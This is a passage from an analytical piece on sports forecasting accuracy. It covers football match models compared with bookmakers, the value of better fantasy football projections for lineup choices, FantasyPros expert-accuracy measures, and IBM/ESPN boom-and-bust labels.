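Csurilla and Csató also repeated the comparison seven times, each time leaving out some matches, such as finals or games with extra time. The equal-weight pool still had the best probability score every time. These checks show that a few unusual games did not produce the result, but they are not independent confirmations because they use mostly the same matches.

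The study's design limits how far its results apply to weekly forecasts. A forecast for a match in March used a rating from September and a squad value from the season before, so neither source reflected recent results, injuries or, in general, the summer's transfers. A weekly forecaster would have more recent versions of both. The combination was more accurate than either source alone, but Csurilla and Csató did not compare it with betting odds, the strongest benchmark, because they wanted to know what tournament organizers could predict before a competition starts.

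### A combined model against the bookmakers

*Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024* (Groll, Hvattum and colleagues, 2024) does make that comparison, for the European Championship for national teams. It combines three statistical models that each predict how many goals a team will score: a regression that drops unhelpful variables (LASSO), an average of many decision trees (a random forest), and XGBoost, the method in the Princeton thesis. All three use the same eight inputs, including the squad's market value, ratings from past matches, ratings of individual players, and a team strength derived from bookmakers' odds on the tournament winner.

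Groll and colleagues tested the models on the 195 matches of the five championships from 2004 to 2020. They trained the models on four tournaments, forecast the fifth, and repeated this until they had forecast all five. The share of correct results is based on whether each match was a win, draw or loss after 90 minutes.

| Forecast | Correct results | Ranked probability score | Average miss, goal difference |
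|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 95 | 0.2028 | 1.180 |
| Random forest | 95 | 0.2016 | 1.167 |
| XGBoost | 93 | 0.2105 | 1.197 |
| Combined model | 96 | 0.2015 | 1.167 |
| Bookmakers | 101 | 0.1973 | not available |

Of the four models, the combined model had the best probability score and predicted the most results correctly, but it barely beat the random forest, with one more correct match and a probability score better by 0.0001. The random forest alone did very slightly better on goal difference, and LASSO was best at predicting each team's goals.

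Even that small lead overstates the benefit of combining. Groll and colleagues tried all 231 mixes of the three models in steps of 5% and kept the one with the best average over three measures. It gave 85% of the weight to the forest, 15% to LASSO and none to XGBoost. They chose these weights on the same 195 matches they used to measure the combination's accuracy, so some of the lead must come from chance in picking the best of 231 mixes. It would have been better to choose the weights on four tournaments and test them on the fifth, as they did for the models themselves.

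The bookmakers did better on all three measures that Groll and colleagues could calculate for them. They predicted only five more of the 195 results correctly, which could easily be luck, but this fits the NFL evidence. The bookmakers also had two advantages. Their match odds date from just before each game, when injuries and lineups were clearer, while the models' inputs were fixed before the tournament. The odds also reflect the opinions of everyone who bet on that match. The models already used some of the market's information, since their two most important inputs were squad value and the strength derived from tournament odds.

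## How much does a better projection help someone choosing a lineup?

A manager choosing between two receivers for one open spot needs to guess which will score more. If a site projects 13 points for one and 10 for the other, the choice is harder than it looks, because a 3-point gap is small compared with the luck in both scores.

### From a gap to a probability

Assume that the projections are calibrated and that each player's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points, unrelated to the other player's error. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √(7² + 7²) = 7√2, or 9.9 points, and its average is the projected gap. The chance that the player with the higher projection scores more is

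Φ(gap / 7√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. For a 3-point gap, z is 3/9.9 = 0.30 and the chance is 62%.

| Projected gap | Gap divided by 9.9 | Chance that the higher projection wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 69% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 84% |

A manager who always starts the player projected to score 3 points more will start the lower scorer in six or seven weeks of a 17-week season. Better forecasting barely changes this. Even if a forecaster knew both players' true averages exactly, each player's score would still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. A player whose true average was 3 points higher would outscore the other only 63% of the time. Projections that are too spread out make the odds a little worse than the table shows. With a calibration slope of 0.8, a projected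 gap of 3 points means an expected gap of 2.4, and the chance falls to 60%.

### When a smaller error changes the lineup

Switching to a more accurate source changes a manager's score only if the new source ranks some players in a different order. Subtracting 1.4 points from every receiver's projection might lower the RMSE, but it would not change any choice between receivers. IBM and ESPN's combined projection could have improved on ESPN's entirely by correcting a general bias. If so, it would help only with a spot open to several positions, and only if the bias differed between those positions.

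Suppose, generously, that the gain came entirely from new information about individual players. If ESPN projects 12.4 points for one receiver and 12.0 for another, and the combined projections are 12.1 and 12.5, the manager switches to the second receiver and gains 0.4 points on average, but still has only a 51.6% chance of having picked the higher scorer.

IBM reduced the average squared error by 0.41, which corresponds to a typical adjustment of √0.41 = 0.64 points per player. If the candidates' ESPN projections have a standard deviation of 2 points, and both the projections and the adjustments follow bell curves, the adjustments would reverse the order of two candidates in about 10% of choices. Each reversal would gain about 0.6 points on average. A manager with three such choices a week would see about five reversals in a season and gain about 3 points in total. The weekly margin between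 two lineups of nine players has a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the extra points would produce roughly one more win every 25 seasons.

Larger improvements are worth more. The next table compares choosing by each source with tossing a coin. It uses the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 6.5 points for luck and 2.6 points for each site's own misjudgement, and assumes a standard deviation of 2 points for the candidates' true averages.

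| Source | RMSE | Points gained per choice | Points gained per season (51 choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 7.00 | 0.69 | 35 |
| Average of two sites | 6.75 | 0.83 | 42 |
| Average of five sites | 6.60 | 0.98 | 50 |
| Players' true averages | 6.50 | 1.13 | 58 |

Averaging two sites lowers the RMSE by less than 4% but makes the choices about 20% more valuable, because luck accounts for most of the RMSE and has no effect on which player is the better choice. A small percentage fall in RMSE can therefore understate the benefit to a manager. The gain in points is still small, though, and the table assumes that the sites' misjudgements are unrelated. If their correlation is 0.8, averaging five sites gains only 2 points a season more than using one.

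Checking who is playing helps much more than a better projection. A manager who leaves an injured player in the lineup when a substitute would have scored 10 points on average loses more points that week than IBM's improvement would add in three seasons.

### What FantasyPros' percentages measured

FantasyPros has scored experts' weekly advice since 2009, and its older figures can be turned into points. Through the 2015 season it used a measure called Prediction Accuracy Yield, or PAY. It compared players in pairs, as a manager does, and calculated

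PAY = points earned / points possible.

The points possible in a pair are the difference between the two players' scores. In an example that FantasyPros wrote for a contest between fan forums, Felix Jones scores 25 and DeAngelo Williams 10, so 15 points are possible. Jeremy Maclin scores 25 and Mario Manningham 23, so only 2 are possible. An expert who prefers Jones and Manningham gets one of the two choices right and earns 15 of the 17 possible points, a PAY of 88%. An expert who prefers Williams and Maclin also gets one right but earns only 2 points, a PAY of 12%.

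PAY is a share of the points at stake between players, not of all the points available. Readers often took it for the share of correct picks, according to FantasyPros' *Frequently Asked Questions*. FantasyPros' *2011’s Most Accurate Experts* (2011) wrongly says that following the best quarterback expert, whose PAY was 70.3%, would have brought in over 70% of all available fantasy points. A manager who got both choices in the example wrong would have a PAY of zero and still score 33 of a possible 50 points.

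Picking at random gives a PAY of about 50%. If projected and actual gaps follow bell curves, and r is the correlation between them, then PAY is (1 + r)/2 and the share of correct picks is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians. A PAY of 60% means r is 0.2 and about 56% of picks are correct.

In FantasyPros' *Fantasy Football Accuracy*, the winning experts' overall scores were 62.6% in 2012, 61.1% in 2013, 60.7% in 2014 and 59.9% in 2015. Over those four seasons, the 27 experts with scores for every year from 2011 to 2015 ranged from 53.7% to 62.3%. The claim that good experts are "55% to 65% accurate" comes from these scores. The decline in the winning score doesn't show that experts got worse, since some seasons are harder to predict than others.

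These scores are close to those in the earlier example, where a single site would have a PAY of 59% and someone who knew every player's true average would have only 65%. The match is only rough, because the example's inputs are guesses and FantasyPros compared many more pairs than just a manager's close calls. Still, it suggests that an expert at 60% may not have much room to improve.

Differences between experts are easier to judge when converted to points. Two players' scores typically differ by about 8 points, so each percentage point of PAY is worth about 0.08 points per choice. In 2015 the winner beat the 20th-ranked expert by 2.4 percentage points, or 0.19 points per choice, which adds up to about 10 points over 51 choices. Avoiding a poor source matters more than finding the best one. In 4for4's *2010-2012 FantasyPros Accuracy Results*, the best three-year average was 62.4% and the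 worst was 54.4%, a difference of about 33 points a season.

Skill helped determine which experts ranked players most accurately. FantasyPros' *2015's Most Accurate Fantasy Football Experts* reports that six of that year's top 10 had also been in the top 10 the year before. With more than 120 experts, fewer than one would be expected to repeat by luck alone. The article also mentions over 5 million predictions, but that number overstates the evidence, because one receiver's huge game decides his comparisons with every other receiver at once.

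PAY also directly measures how much combining experts helps with lineup choices. FantasyPros' *How Accurate are Expert Consensus Rankings?* (2011) scored the consensus of more than 40 experts for the 2010 season at 60.5%. Only one individual did better, John Paulsen at 61.3%, and the middle expert had 58.5%. Following the consensus therefore gained about 8 points a season over following a typical expert. A consensus of the previous year's five best experts scored 60.6%. A consensus of the five best experts of 2010 itself scored 61.6%, but nobody could have picked them in advance.

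FantasyPros (2016) announced a replacement for PAY in July 2016, citing greater transparency and flexibility among its reasons. The new measure is the total absolute error described earlier, which converts ranks into points. Martin explains that FantasyPros converts each week's total into standard deviations above or below the average expert, drops each expert's worst week and adds up the rest. This combines easy and hard weeks fairly, but it means the final score no longer translates into points for a manager, as PAY roughly did.

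The results since then mostly confirm that some experts are consistently good. In FantasyPros' *2024 Fantasy Football Weekly Rankings* (2025), Tyler Orginski came first, and Sean Koerner, who came third, had not finished below 14th in 11 years. For 2025, the latest full season, FantasyPros ranked Justin Boone of Yahoo first. Patrick Thorman came second, his fourth straight year in the top four of a field of well over 100. The article gives placings but not scores, so a manager can't tell how many points they would have gained by following Boone instead of the 50th-ranked expert.

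### When the highest projection is the wrong pick

So far, the goal has been to score as many points as possible on average. But a manager in a weekly head-to-head match only needs to outscore one opponent, so the spread of possible scores matters as well as the projection.

A manager whose lineup is projected to lose by 20 points has a slightly better chance of winning with a volatile player in the last spot than with a steady one, even if both are projected for 12 points. Suppose the steady player has a standard deviation of 5 points, the volatile one 12, and everyone else in both lineups 7. The steady player then gives a 24.7% chance of winning and the volatile one 26.1%. A manager favoured by 20 points does better with the steady player, winning 75.3% of the time instead of 73.9%.

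For the underdog, the volatile player would still be the better choice if his projection were up to 1.3 points lower, which is more than most improvements in forecasting would add. But in a nearly even match, volatility gives almost no advantage, and the manager should start the player with the higher projection.

Daily fantasy contests, in which people enter a new lineup each day for money, make the difference much larger. Hunter and colleagues describe two common types, 50/50 contests, in which every lineup above the median wins the same amount, and top-heavy contests, in which most of the money goes to the few best lineups out of thousands. In the hockey contests they studied, the best lineups were projected to score around 30 points, but winning took nearly 60.

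Suppose a lineup is projected to score 30 points, with a standard deviation of 10. It reaches 60 about once in 740 tries. Raising its projection by a full point improves that to about once in 540. Choosing players who tend to score well in the same games, which fantasy players call "stacking", helps much more, and Hunter and colleagues did this deliberately. A goal earns its scorer 3 points and up to two teammates 2 points each for assists, so one goal can add 7 points to a lineup that includes all three. If the scores of teammates on the same forward line have a correlation of 0.3, a lineup with three players from one line and two from another has a standard deviation of 11.3. It then reaches 60 points about once in 260 tries, with the projection still at 30.

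Stacking doesn't help in a 50/50 contest. If the median lineup scores 27, the unstacked lineup beats it 62% of the time and the stacked one 60%.

Hunter and colleagues' program picks the lineup with the highest projected total that fits the salary budget and follows a set of stacking rules. The version with the most rules requires

- no skater who is playing against the lineup's own goalie
- three players from one forward line and at least two from another
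- only defensemen who play on their team's first power-play unit
- players from exactly three teams.

The program then repeats the process to build up to 200 lineups, limiting how many players each one shares with the earlier ones so that they don't all fail together. A limit of seven shared players out of nine worked best on nights with fewer than four games, and a limit of four worked best on nights with more than nine games.

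The researchers calculated what these lineups would have earned against the real entries in 38 top-heavy contests in late 2015. Lineups without stacking had the lowest average profit, and the version with the most rules had the highest with 100 or 200 entries. A few very large wins produced much of the profit, and the researchers compared all the settings on the same 38 contests, so the exact ranking of the rules is uncertain. But they also won about $15,000 in real contests.

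In the same test, Hunter and colleagues built lineups using each of their two projection sites alone, both sites together, and both sites plus the goalie's chance of winning. The last version was best or close to best for every number of lineups, but they could not say that any version had a clear advantage. Which players they put together had a more visible effect than whose projections they used.

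### Boom, bust and other labels

The spread of a player's scores can matter, so an app could help by showing it. ESPN tries to do this in its app with boom and bust probabilities from IBM. An underdog would want a player who is likely to boom, and a favourite would avoid one who is likely to bust.

Baughman and colleagues report accuracies of 67% for booms and 55% for busts, which suggest that only the boom label is much use. If those accuracies apply equally to players who did and didn't boom or bust, a player with the boom label would boom about 25% of the time, compared with about 14% of all players in a week. That difference is useful to an underdog. A player with the bust label would bust 34% of the time, compared with about 30% of all players, which is little reason to bench him.

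Baughman and colleagues write that players with high bust probabilities "significantly overscored their projections on average". Taken literally, this means the players the system rated most likely to disappoint were good players to start. This may be a wording mistake, but the paper doesn't give the average scores needed to check.

Managers should also avoid counting the labels twice. The combined projection already includes the boom and bust probabilities, so raising it for a player with a boom label would exaggerate his prospects.

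IBM and ESPN surveyed more than a thousand fantasy players towards the end of the 2018 season. Over 80% of those who had used the feature said it helped them enjoy fantasy football more. Some respondents asked for a clear definition of the "boom" and "bust" labels. Enjoyment is not evidence of accuracy, and people who disliked the feature had probably stopped using it. A more useful study would compare the lineups that managers set before and after they looked at the labels.

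The app has since added more aids, including a set that IBM (2025) announced in September 2025. According to BetaNews, the app's home page now has an AI-generated overview of each week's standout players. Tech Brew's *On the field with IBM's fantasy football operation* also lists grades for trades and for picking up unowned players, and categories such as "buy low, sell high". The audience for these aids is growing because the National Football League closed its own season-long game before the 2026 season and made ESPN's the official one, as The Walt Disney Company explained to managers moving their leagues.

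Tech Brew gives no error figures for any of these features, and the published accuracy figures still appear to be from the 2018 system. Its projections and labels may have improved a lot since then, but users can't tell.

Some of the newer categories would be easy to check. Technology Magazine's *IBM's AI Finds Its Ideal Testing Ground in Fantasy Football* describes "Sure Thing" players as having dependable minimum scores and "Game Breakers" as likely to beat their projections. Even calibrated projections tend to be too high more often than too low, so if Game Breakers beat theirs most of the time, either their scores are unusually distributed or ESPN should raise its projections for them. ESPN could count how often Game Breakers beat their projections and compare that with the rate for unlabelled players who have the same position and projection.
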